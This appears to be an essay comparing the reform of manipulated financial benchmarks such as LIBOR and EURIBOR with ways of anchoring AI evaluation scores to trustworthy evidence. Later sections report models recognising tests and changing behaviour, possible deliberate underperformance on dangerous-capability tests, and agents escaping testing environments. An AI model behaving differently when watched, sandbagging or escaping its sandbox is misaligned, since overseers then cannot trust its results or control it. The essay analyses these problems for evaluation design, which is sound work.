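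Duffie and Dworczak's ideal weights start near zero, rise with the size of the deal and then level off, so that a trader with an exceptionally large stake cannot dominate the fixing with one enormous deal. But levelling off rewards splitting. If a loan of $500 million counts no more than a loan of $100 million, a manipulator who borrows the $500 million in five parts gets five times the influence. The volume-weighted average price, a common method, removes this reward by making weights proportional to size, so the parts count for as much as the whole. In the working paper, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) show that it is the best linear unbiased method if the administrator can't detect or deter splitting. The published version adds a rule that withstands a certain form of collusion.

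They also conclude that an administrator should not try to remove all manipulation, even where that is possible. Suppose there are 100 deals a day, and each honest price misses the fair one by about five basis points, independently of the others. If the administrator averages only the four largest deals, which are too expensive for anyone to distort, the benchmark will typically be off by 2.5 basis points. If it averages all 100, manipulators can move the benchmark by about one basis point in either direction, but random error falls to half a basis point. The typical error from both sources combined is then about 1.1 basis points.

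This conclusion depends on treating an honest error and one caused by manipulation as equally bad. A pension fund that lost money to a manipulator would probably disagree, and people may abandon a rate they know traders are distorting, however accurate it is. Duffie and Dworczak's calculation leaves out that loss of trust, as well as fines, which might reduce manipulation without discarding any data.

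### Fining deals that look wrong

Coulter and colleagues start from a LIBOR that is simply the average of the rates at which the panel banks borrowed. The administrator then fines any bank whose deals are too far from a comparison rate. Other banks' deals alone are a poor basis for that rate, because those banks may be manipulating too. So the administrator collects a separate set of figures after it has calculated LIBOR, when they can no longer affect it:

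1. Each bank states the lowest rate at which it would lend to each of the others.
2. For each borrower, the administrator draws a rate at random.
3. If any banks had said they would lend to that borrower at the drawn rate or less, the administrator picks one of them, and that bank has to lend at the drawn rate.
4. The administrator itself takes the loan, and repays it only if the borrower would have repaid a similar one.

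A bank does best by answering truthfully. Suppose the lowest rate at which it would lend is 4.00%. If it reports 4.10% and the administrator draws 4.05%, it misses a profitable loan. If it reports 3.90% and the administrator draws 3.95%, it may have to lend at a loss.

The fine grows with the square of the gap between a bank's deal and the comparison rate. If 16 banks make one deal each and one of them overpays by ten basis points, its best choice without a fine, the average rises by 0.625 basis points. With a fine that rises three times as steeply as the bank's own trading loss, and an accurate comparison rate, the bank's best choice falls to 2.5 basis points and its effect on the average to about 0.16. A larger fine would reduce this effect further, but only an unlimited one would bring it to zero. Coulter and colleagues conclude that the administrator should set the fine as high as the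 rules allow.

They also find that recruiting more banks helps more than getting more deals from each. Four banks with four deals each supply as many deals as sixteen banks with one each, but in the model their average squared error from manipulation is four times as large, because fewer opposing interests cancel out.

These results assume that every bank knows every other bank's true borrowing rate, and that the banks' stakes in LIBOR are independent. The model leaves out lowballing. It can allow for a bank that always pays more than the rest, provided the administrator knows by how much, but in a crisis those differences change quickly and the administrator might fine a bank for being in trouble. Banks that deal with one another every day could also agree to misstate their lending rates, as Coulter and colleagues acknowledge. With 16 banks, the administrator would need 240 stated rates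 for each tenor.

When there are too few deals, Coulter and colleagues propose computing LIBOR directly from the banks' stated lending rates. These rates are in effect committed quotes, because a bank may have to honour them. But using them to set LIBOR gives banks a reason to distort them again, and the main deterrent is the risk of making a bad loan.

### When to drop the extremes

Hernando-Veciana judges averaging formulas by the minimum cost of moving the fixing to a given target, with a higher cost being better. The best formula depends on how much of the cost of altering a price is fixed and how much rises with the size of the change. If there are no fixed costs, the ordinary mean is best, because the manipulator has to shift every price a little. If there are only fixed costs, the median is best, because it ignores a few extreme prices.

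When both matter, the best formula can be a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values as LIBOR did. Suppose there are 100 identical prices. Altering one of them costs $12 plus the square of the change in basis points, so a change of two basis points costs $16. A manipulator wants to raise the fixing by one basis point:

| Formula | Cheapest manipulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Raise 29 prices by about 3.4 basis points | $693 |
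| Median | Raise about half the prices by 1 basis point | $650 |
| Mean after dropping the top and bottom 25 | Raise 50 prices by 2 basis points | $800 |

With these costs, no other degree of trimming does better than a quarter at each end, which was LIBOR's formula. If the fixed cost were $4 or less, not trimming would be best. As the fixed cost rises above $4, the administrator should trim more, until the formula approaches the median.

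The result for trimmed means assumes that all honest prices are the same, which is roughly true on a busy exchange but was not true of banks' borrowing costs in a crisis. Hernando-Veciana had blockchain markets in mind, where altering each price requires a transaction and a fee. For a panel of banks, recruiting each extra submitter plausibly takes a fixed amount of effort, which is an argument for trimming. Prices that are harder to move, perhaps because more people were trading at the time, should get more weight in a mean.

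### Fifteen deals in a year

In LIBOR's last years, after the number of rates had fallen from 150 to 35, its administrator told banks to use the best available of three levels of input. Level 1 was the bank's own recent deals of sufficient size. Level 2 was a figure derived from deals, for example by updating older ones or interpolating between neighbouring tenors. Level 3 was expert judgement, an estimate the bank made when it had too few relevant deals.

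Too many submissions still needed Level 3. Bailey reported that for one combination of currency and tenor, about a dozen banks had made only fifteen deals of potentially qualifying size in all of 2016. Those banks would have made roughly 3,000 submissions for that rate that year, or 200 for every deal. Bailey called the example extreme, but even dollar deals could be scarce. Coulter and colleagues cite Duffie and Stein's finding that on some days in 2012 there were no deals in the one-month or six-month dollar tenor. In the week of 16 March 2020, as the pandemic disrupted markets, more than half of the 35 rates had no transaction-based submission.

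Weights, fines and trimming only work on prices that exist, so none of them could help where there were no transactions. An administrator can find more transactions by accepting smaller ones, other kinds of lender or a longer period, and Duffie and Dworczak recommend broadening the range for this reason. But each extension changes what the rate measures. For example, if a central bank cuts interest rates by half a percentage point on Thursday, the rates on Wednesday's loans are about 50 basis points too high, which is a hundred times the distortion in Deutsche Bank's submission of November 2005.

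Bailey thought banks were unlikely to return to this kind of borrowing. The regulators could either measure a different market, where people did trade, or accept a formula that estimated the rate when there were no deals.

### Committed quotes in the swap market

ISDAFIX, a financial benchmark for interest rate swaps, was easier to reform because dealers were already posting committed quotes. Its administrator used to ask 16 banks each day for the midpoint of the prices at which they would trade a swap of standard size. In 2013 it emerged that banks had manipulated these submissions as well. On 31 March 2015 the rate, by then called the ICE swap rate, switched to the order books of several electronic trading venues, where dealers post offers that others can accept. The administrator takes snapshots of the order books at random moments, so a trader who wants to distort the rate must leave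 a false offer open for longer and risk having to honour it.

Aquilina, Steffen and colleagues, in *The power of benchmarks*, studied orders on one of those venues, Trad-X, from August 2014 to December 2015. The estimated cost of buying and then selling a ten-year dollar swap fell from 0.78 to 0.70 basis points, which they report as an 11% reduction. To check whether the whole market had become cheaper, they compared the ten-year swap with the twelve-year dollar swap, which had no ISDAFIX rate. Trading in the twelve-year swap improved less. They estimate that cheaper electronic trading in the ten-year swap saved people on the platform about $7 million between April and December 2015. According to *Restoring trust in financial benchmarks*, an article from ECFI, a University of Edinburgh research centre, the study later appeared in the *Journal of Financial Markets* as "The visible hand" (2022).

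The comparison makes it plausible that the reform helped the market, but gives little evidence of how. Regulation of the rate began on the same day as the new method, so either could have attracted traders. The clearest improvement came on 26 March, three trading days before the switch, which might mean that traders anticipated it. Aquilina and Steffen also worked for the regulator whose policy they were assessing. Most importantly, they measured the cost of trading swaps, and lower costs do not prove that the rate became more accurate or harder to manipulate.

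A later evaluation by the same regulator, which also covered other reformed financial benchmarks, was less favourable. Markets Media quotes its conclusion that the changes were "beneficial for already liquid markets". In markets with little trading, the perceived risk of getting into trouble with regulators may have driven away some of the remaining traders, which would leave fewer transactions to base a benchmark on.

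### New rates from overnight loans

For the dollar and sterling, the authorities chose to measure a different market. The Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York first published in 2018, measures the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government debt. The Sterling Overnight Index Average (SONIA) measures the cost of borrowing sterling overnight without collateral. Central banks collect data from everyone relevant to the market, so they don't need to choose a panel, and nobody submits an opinion. SOFR is a volume-weighted median and SONIA is a volume-weighted mean of the middle half of the market, so both combine the two defences that theorists studied separately.

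Overnight loans are plentiful because banks and funds have to lend or borrow cash every day. *Three decades of Euribor* (Gómez Yubero, Ollero García-Agulló and Palomero Aguilar, 2026) reports that unsecured euro loans averaged €233 billion a day in the last quarter of 2024, and that overnight loans account for 86% of that volume, or about €200 billion a day. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, if a volume-weighted rate counted all of these overnight loans, a trader would need a net position of more than €200 billion to profit from distorting a single loan.

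A borrower can't work out the next three months' interest from an overnight rate, so most contracts use an average of past rates. If the rate is 4.00% for the first half of a three-month period and 3.50% for the second half, the borrower pays about 3.75%, but learns this only when the period is nearly over. A company with a finance department can cope with that, but it is awkward for a household that wants to know its next mortgage payment. Spanish law also requires lenders to announce a change at least 15 days in advance.

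Administrators can also compute a forward-looking rate from the prices of derivatives on the overnight rate, which reflect what traders expect that rate to be. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wanted people to use such rates only where necessary, and generally not for further derivatives. Otherwise, a large volume of contracts might again depend on a rate based on far fewer trades.

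### What disappeared with bank credit risk

LIBOR also included a premium for bank credit risk, which the new rates leave out by design. A lender who makes a bank an unsecured three-month loan wants compensation for the risk that the bank will fail. That premium rose when banks looked weak, and LIBOR rose with it. A loan that is secured by government debt or repaid the next morning carries hardly any such risk.

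Banks had found this useful. Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion at a floating rate and raises the money by borrowing for three months at a time. In a panic, lenders charge all banks one percentage point more. If the loan is tied to LIBOR, the bank's customers pay an extra $2.5 million over the next three months, which covers its higher costs. If it is tied to SOFR, the bank has to pay those costs itself.

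Bailey found it hard to see why a company or a homeowner would benefit from paying more whenever banks became less creditworthy. Banks had also largely stopped borrowing in this way, so LIBOR no longer matched their own costs well. And many people used LIBOR derivatives to protect themselves against changes in the general level of interest rates, a purpose for which the premium for bank credit risk was irrelevant. On this view, the move away from LIBOR deprived most users of nothing they needed, while ending a form of insurance that customers had been providing to banks.

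The public also lost a warning signal. Gómez Yubero and colleagues show that the gap between EURIBOR, which still includes the premium, and rates with almost no credit risk widened abruptly in the pandemic and again in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse ran into trouble. But LIBOR had been an unreliable signal, because banks understated their borrowing costs most when the danger was greatest.

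The premium for bank risk is also hard to read from published rates. The Bank of Finland's *Euribor rates* (2026) lists three-month EURIBOR at 2.811% and the euro overnight rate, €STR, at 2.445% on 26 November 2026. The gap of about 37 basis points includes any rise in interest rates that traders expected over the next three months, as well as the premium for bank risk.

Some American firms tried to bring the premium back with "credit-sensitive" rates, such as AMERIBOR, BSBY and the ICE Bank Yield Index. These rates drew on banks' short-term debt, a fairly small market that can shrink sharply in a crisis, as it did in 2020. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body for securities regulators, concluded that such rates did not fully meet its standards on the sufficiency and quality of data. ICE dropped its index because it could not secure enough data. A rate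 that measures what banks pay for longer loans still depends on banks taking out those loans.

### How EURIBOR survived

European authorities reformed EURIBOR instead of replacing it, partly because millions of mortgages depended on it. Its administrator, the European Money Markets Institute (EMMI), first worked on a process called Euribor plus. GlobalCapital's *EMMI decides not to transition to Euribor plus* reports that EMMI dropped it after a trial. In 2019 EMMI adopted a three-level method much like LIBOR's, and in 2024 it abolished the level that relied on judgement. Banks now send EMMI data on their transactions, and it calculates each bank's contribution by formula. As before, it then discards the highest and lowest contributions and averages the rest.

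EMMI's *Methodology* sets out the order in which the formulas apply. Level 1 is the volume-weighted average of the bank's own deals of at least €10 million (€20 million until 2021) in the relevant maturity. If there are too few deals, EMMI tries Level 2.1, which interpolates from the bank's contributions for neighbouring maturities. Level 2.2 uses deals whose maturities fall between the benchmark's, such as a four-month loan. Level 2.3 takes the bank's contribution from an earlier day and adjusts it for later changes in interest rates and credit risk.

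In theory, then, every contribution descends from a real deal, but often from an old one. EMMI's *Euribor® Transparency Indicators* (2026) give the percentage of contributions that came from each level in January 2026:

| Source of the contribution | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own deals (Level 1) | 63 | 31 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Neighbouring maturities (2.1) | – | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
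| In-between maturities (2.2) | 4 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Earlier contributions, adjusted (2.3) | 33 | 49 | 68 | 66 | 73 |

On an average day, only about three of the 21 panel banks had three-month deals to report at Level 1. The deals behind the three-month rate totaled €6.2 billion over the whole month. Other banks supplied a fifth of that money. For the one-week rate, other banks supplied only 5%, while central banks and other public institutions supplied 87%. EURIBOR still stands for "Euro Interbank Offered Rate", but it now measures what banks pay to large lenders of many kinds.

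Abolishing judgement did not create new deals. ING's *Rates Euribor gets an update* (2024) notes that in January 2024 about 44% of contributions for six and twelve months still relied on banks' own estimates and models. Two years later, no more than a fifth of the contributions for those maturities came from Level 1. A formula now produced most of the contributions that had once relied on judgement. This makes the process more honest, because a submitter can't change a formula as a favour to a colleague. EMMI (2024), which was about to welcome two new banks to the panel, says the change has also made joining more attractive.

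The remaining weakness is that one distorted deal can affect a bank's contributions for days. If a bank overpays for a three-month loan on Monday and makes no further deals that week, its contributions on the following days may start from Monday's inflated rate. In *Update to the Euribor Methodology following the 2025 Annual Review* (2026), EMMI announced that from 29 June Levels 2.1 and 2.2 would use recent values of EURIBOR itself for their adjustments, instead of the bank's own past contributions. This reduces a bank's influence over its own later figures, but leaves Level 2.3, the most heavily used, in place.

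EMMI periodically recalculates three-month EURIBOR from the much larger set of deals that banks report to the European Central Bank. According to Gómez Yubero and colleagues, the two versions normally differ by less than three basis points. This suggests that EURIBOR has no gross errors, but three basis points is more than traders' shading typically added to LIBOR.

In the crisis of 2020, EURIBOR and actual deals came apart. Lending for longer periods almost dried up, and the few loans that banks did obtain were expensive. The European Central Bank's own three-month rate, an average of actual deals, rose well above EURIBOR, which was relying on its lower levels, including the judgement that EMMI had not yet abolished. The central bank's rate also covers loans from large companies, which EURIBOR excludes, but Gómez Yubero and colleagues attribute most of the gap at that time to EURIBOR's method.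 They regard the smoothing as a virtue, because it spares people with long contracts from a spike caused by a handful of desperate loans. (One of them works for BBVA, a panel bank, and another for the Spanish regulator that helps to supervise EURIBOR.)

A mortgage borrower would probably agree with them. But a lender could complain that EURIBOR understated banks' borrowing costs during a crisis, as LIBOR had in 2008, even though this time the understatement didn't require anyone to lie.

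## What an AI score could be anchored to

Even the most out-of-date contribution to EURIBOR starts from a loan that somebody made. An AI score also starts from answers the model actually gave, but it gave them only because the developer decided to run a test.

The record of a loan is useful to a benchmark administrator for three reasons. The bank borrowed because it needed money, so the record would exist even without the benchmark. The lender has a matching record and wanted a high rate as much as the bank wanted a low one. And a bank that overpays to push the benchmark up loses money on the loan. Evans and Abrantes-Metz, in *Seven Principles for Reforming Financial Benchmarks*, assume that submitters will almost always have an interest in the result. They argue that transactions tend to offset those interests naturally, whereas quotes need some commitment that discourages fraud.

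An ordinary AI score has none of these advantages. The developer runs the test to get a number, nobody sits on the other side, and choosing a favourable setting costs almost nothing. Four other kinds of evidence might do better:

| Possible anchor | Would the record exist anyway? | Who is on the other side? | What does distortion cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model version anyone can call | No | Anyone who reruns the test | Mostly reputation |
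| A signed or attested record of the test | No | An outside evaluator, if one supplies the questions | A lot for forgery, little for selective reporting |
| Data from real use | Yes | The user | Little, if only the developer holds the data |
| Payment by result, warranties and insurance | Yes | A customer or insurer | Money, up to the contract's limit |

### A model version that anyone can call

Developers sell access to their models through APIs, which let a customer's program send questions and receive answers. A developer could agree to publish scores only for dated versions that anyone can use through its API, and to state the settings used. The score would then resemble a committed quote, because the developer would have to deliver the same performance to anyone who asked.

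Under such a rule, OpenAI could have advertised o3's result of more than 25% on FrontierMath only if it sold the December version with the computing budget used for that result. Customers would have learned from the price how much that performance cost.

A bank that posts a false quote loses money as soon as somebody accepts it. But if an outsider fails to reproduce a developer's score, the developer loses some reputation and the outsider has paid for the test. Careful checking is also laborious, because an outsider needs about 2,100 new questions, which the developer can't have trained on, to estimate a score near 70% with a standard error of one point.

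Some outsiders do this work anyway. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to the full title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure", and access to a model doesn't solve that problem.

The version also has to stay the same. A developer could change the software around a model without changing its name, or give well-known test questions more computing time than ordinary ones, and an outsider who sees only the answers would struggle to notice. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing a model in this way also sends the questions to its owner in plain text. They may then end up in training data by accident, even if the owner has promised not to store them. The paper cites earlier research that found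 strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

### Signed records and sealed hardware

A developer could publish a complete record of each test, with the questions, answers and settings, and sign it digitally. The signature would show that nobody had altered the record since, but the developer could still sign a made-up record. Ruling that out requires running the test on a machine the developer can't tamper with.

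Some processors can create an "enclave", a sealed area whose contents the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software the enclave is running. The attestation identifies files by their hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file.

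Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test AI models with this technology:

1. The enclave starts up and produces an attestation, which the developer and the evaluator both check.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions and scoring program.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result.
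4. It signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program, and publishes this in a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ.

The last step would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4 Maverick, because the released model's hash would not have matched the hash of the version Meta entered in Chatbot Arena. Part of this already exists commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs models in enclaves and lets anyone verify which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions Microsoft has approved.

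Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype around a small Llama model. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip, the kind of hardware that normally runs AI models. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model on the graphics chip scored 58.9% and could also take in longer text. Even a valid attestation for the compressed version would therefore be a poor guide to the original's performance.

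Newer graphics chips support enclaves themselves, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. Their pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests by the industry consortium MLCommons, and on private questions about harmful content from Singapore's AI safety institute. This was a big advance on a 2024 trial, in which the British AI safety institute and Anthropic tested GPT-2, a very old model, on five rows of data. But Flash Lite is far smaller than the models that developers advertise most heavily, and Schnabl and colleagues expected that models too large for one graphics chip would need extra preparation.

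The evaluator also has to trust the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its contents unless those two companies collude or somebody finds a flaw in the software or hardware. Anyone can rebuild most of the software from public source code and check that its hash matches, but the manufacturer keeps the lowest layers secret. In the pilot, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so one of the two companies that could collude had a direct interest in the result. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, but an evaluator would have a stronger guarantee if another company ran the cloud.

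A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip manufacturer. It proves mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to language models.

The developer first publishes a hash-like commitment to the model's weights. It can then prove that those weights produce the claimed result on a public set of texts, and an auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. But according to Schnabl and colleagues, such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than enclaves.

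Both techniques establish that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test, but they can't show that the result is representative. A developer could test 27 versions in enclaves and publish the record for only the best one, and everything in that record would be true. The record would also be true if the model had trained on imitations of the questions, or if the developer had given it poor tools for a test of dangerous abilities.

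A fixed testing timetable would give a developer less choice over which version's results to report. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests hardware that could prove a developer had run certain automated tests at regular intervals during training. The developer would then have to report bad results along with good ones, as a LIBOR bank had to submit a rate every morning. The developer could still try out many versions on other machines first, unless the hardware covered those too.

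### Data from real use

People who use a model for their own work create records that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, draws on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give its coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures. In October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

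The researchers delegated these tasks because they wanted the results, so the records come from real work, just as loan records come from real lending. But someone must still decide which tasks to count and which of them succeeded. In an earlier September report with the same main title, OpenAI said it had used an AI classifier to judge success and had excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also disclosed that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

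Excluding uncertain outcomes can change a success rate considerably. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, 40 succeed, 47 fail and 13 are unclear. Excluding the unclear tasks gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if they all failed, to 53%, if they all succeeded.

The choice of tasks matters even more. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If researchers gave the agents only these two kinds of work, and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI itself warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, but an outsider can't work out how much of the increase this explains, because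 only OpenAI has the records.

Companies also measure different things. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) compares OpenAI's figure with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relied partly on Claude's own ratings. Readers can't tell from these percentages which company's agents are better.

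If a bank misreported a loan, the lender could contradict it. The equivalent for AI would be records that users keep themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. Epoch could report this without a developer's permission, and neither developer chose the tasks. But Epoch is only one small research institute, its work is unusual, and grading that work takes much more effort than running an ordinary AI benchmark.

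Developers have records from far more users. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how people inside and outside OpenAI use Codex, its coding tool, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. From the start of the year, the share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. This figure counts requests, whether or not Codex completed the tasks. Two of the researchers hold university posts but contributed as paid contractors for OpenAI. If many large customers instead gave their own records to an outside body, that body could measure success across different kinds of work, much as central banks collect lending data from a whole market.

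### Payment by result, warranties and insurance

A contract can make a false claim expensive. Suppose a developer believes its customer-service agent will settle 70% of complaints but advertises 74%. If the developer has promised the customer $1 for every complaint by which the agent falls short of the advertised rate, it should expect to pay $40,000 on a million complaints. It might still exaggerate to win a large order, but c in the formula for the temptation to shade is no longer close to zero.

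Charging only for settled complaints works similarly. The invoices would exist even if nobody wanted to measure the model, and the customer has a reason to dispute any that are wrong. This is the closest AI equivalent to a bank loan on all three counts.

The fee depends on how the contract defines success. If a complaint counts as settled when the customer stops writing, an agent that wears people down until they give up will earn the fee. The developer could also turn away customers with difficult complaints. A published average of such contracts would reflect both the model's ability and the difficulty of each customer's work, so it would need some of the same adjustments as OpenAI's task data.

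Insurance brings in a third party with its own money at stake. If an insurer charges $200,000 to cover a possible loss of $10 million, it presumably believes that the chance of that loss is below 2%. The premium would be an imperfect guide to risk, like the default-insurance prices that journalists compared with LIBOR submissions, because it would also depend on the customer's precautions and the insurer's profit margin. An insurer might also exclude the failures that outsiders most want priced, out of concern that one flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once.

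### When a model recognises a test

Rerunning a test or certifying its result is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gave some evidence that a model might not. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised tests of its behaviour more often than any model Apollo had examined before.

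Meta then used an AI classifier to search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. On average, Muse Spark suspected a test in 10.9% of cases and clearly recognised one in 3.9%. The rate of suspicion was 17.6% on publicly available tests and 1.0% on internal tests that nobody had discussed in public. The model may have read about the public tests during training, though Meta notes that the internal ones may have seemed more realistic. These figures are minimums, because a model could recognise a test without writing so.

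In 3 of 20 tests, Muse Spark's behaviour differed significantly when it voiced suspicion that it was being tested. One of these tests measured whether it declined to answer questions it had no way of answering. It correctly declined 82% of the time when suspicious and 57% of the time otherwise. But it was suspicious in only 8.5% of cases, so even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised the overall score by about two percentage points. Suspicion may not explain the whole difference, since some questions may be both easier to answer correctly and easier to recognise as tests.

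Meta found no such recognition in its tests of dangerous abilities, where the worry would be that a model deliberately does badly and so looks safer than it is. Meta found no credible evidence of this when it looked in its chemical and biological tests, but conceded that a sufficiently strategic model could produce results that merely looked credible.

A model that recognises a public test will behave as well for an outsider who reruns it as for the developer, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Enclaves can't detect this either, but they let evaluators keep questions secret, which may make a test harder to recognise. Data from real use and payment by result are safer in this respect, since customers are not usually testing the model, but the records will include misbehaviour only if a customer notices it.

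### Questions too dangerous to publish

Outsiders can't judge secret questions. Esposito and Zhang argue that evaluators should protect the questions but publish their procedures. In their model, a question's power to distinguish between AI models shrinks in proportion to its exposure, so a question with an exposure of 0.6 keeps 40% of that power. Publishing the procedures doesn't cause this loss.

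*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes retiring some questions in each round and releasing them for inspection. Evaluators would publish hashes of the questions and answers beforehand, so that any later changes could be detected. This would work well for mathematics or programming.

Delayed publication would not work for questions about making biological weapons, because they stay dangerous, whereas a LIBOR submission is no longer sensitive after three months. The best substitute may be to have a few trusted experts examine the questions, then run them in an enclave and publish the hashes. Everyone else would know that the evaluator had used the approved questions, but would have to trust the experts' judgment that the questions were good.

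### Models that never leave the company

If a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot query it and no customer has a contract for it. The developer has plenty of data, but outsiders see only what the developer allows.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such access can achieve. METR saw extensive private data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, as The Rundown AI reports. The uncertainty range was 1.5 to 2.8. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers could not see much of the basis for those conclusions.

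That opinion was still useful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Evidence about internal models can be poor even before anyone redacts it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging such things accurately. The survey resembles the expert judgement that LIBOR banks used because they had too few deals to report, but an AI developer could replace much of its survey with records of work its models had done.

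### Disasters too rare to count

For the worst risks, there may be no events. If a model completes 10,000 independent test runs without a given kind of failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a model used a million times a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures a day. To show that the rate was below one in a billion, an evaluator would need about three billion runs without a failure under realistic conditions.

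The dozen LIBOR banks with fifteen deals in a year still had those deals to work from. An AI catastrophe that has never happened provides no past events, and their absence doesn't show whether the risk is negligible or just hasn't materialised yet. Customers also learn little about the risk from a developer's contractual promise to pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, because the developer couldn't keep that promise.

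Evaluators could measure something more plentiful than disasters, such as the smaller failures that may come before them, much as the authorities turned to overnight loans. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from testing environments. With a consistent definition of an escape and a record of how many tests the company ran, outsiders could track the escape rate over time. But a count of escapes leaves out the chance that one will end in catastrophe, just as SOFR leaves out the risk that a bank will fail.

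## Independent administrators

Somebody has to decide what counts as an escape, just as somebody has to decide whether a proof is correct or a customer's complaint is settled. In AI this is usually the developer whose model is under test. The LIBOR reformers wanted an independent administrator to take such decisions, but an organisation can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Five questions help to tell these apart:

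1. Ownership: does anybody with a stake in the figure control the organisation?
2. Funding: could anybody with a stake in the figure cut off its money?
3. Control of the method: does the organisation itself choose the questions, the settings and the formula?
4. Access: can it examine the thing it measures without the submitter's permission?
5. Freedom to publish: can it release an unwelcome result, and say who paid for the work?

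Independent access depends on how testers obtain the product, regardless of who owns or employs them. A laboratory that buys cars from ordinary dealers and crashes them has independent access even if a carmaker owns it, but a professor whom nobody can dismiss lacks it if she can test only a car that the manufacturer lends her.

### How LIBOR changed hands

According to HM Treasury, respondents to Wheatley's consultation complained that the BBA lobbied for the same banks it was supposed to oversee. They also saw the BBA's failure to find or punish misconduct as evidence that it was too weak to govern the rate.

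Wheatley preferred a private company to a public body, with regulation as a backstop. He thought a company would have more reason to adapt the rate to users' needs, and he worried that a state takeover of LIBOR would set a precedent for other financial benchmarks. He doubted anyone would take the job without pay, so he recommended letting the new administrator look for ways to make money from it.

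The Hogg Tendering Advisory Committee (2013) ran the tender under Baroness Hogg, who chaired the Financial Reporting Council. Its eight members included Wheatley, officials from the Treasury and the Bank of England, and the chairman of the insurer Legal & General. No panel bank had a seat, but a derivatives association to which many of them belonged had one. The committee invited bids in April 2013 and judged them on finances, technology, governance, handover plans and how likely their vision was to restore LIBOR's credibility. In July it recommended a new subsidiary of NYSE Euronext, an exchange group that ran a London futures exchange, and the BBA accepted.

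The company chosen to run LIBOR changed owners before it took over. Intercontinental Exchange bought its parent, NYSE Euronext, in November 2013 and renamed the subsidiary ICE Benchmark Administration. The subsidiary took over LIBOR on 3 February 2014, as the British government announced in *First day of business for new LIBOR administrator* (2014). An AI evaluator could change owners just as quickly, so any ownership rule has to apply from its appointment until its work ends.

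### The IOSCO principles

In the month of the committee's decision, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) set out what a good administrator should do. IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) contains 19 principles on governance, the quality of the financial benchmark, the quality of its method, and accountability. These bear most directly on independence:

- Principle 3: the administrator should disclose conflicts of interest, including those that come from its owners. It should not reward staff, even indirectly, for the level of the rate.
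- Principle 5: a committee or similar body should challenge the administrator's decisions. If the owner's other businesses create a conflict, users and submitters should have enough seats to counterbalance it.
- Principle 7: the data should come from an active market in which independent buyers and sellers make real deals.
- Principle 9: each published figure should come with a short explanation of the data and judgement behind it.
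- Principle 10: the administrator should check periodically whether the market can still support the rate.
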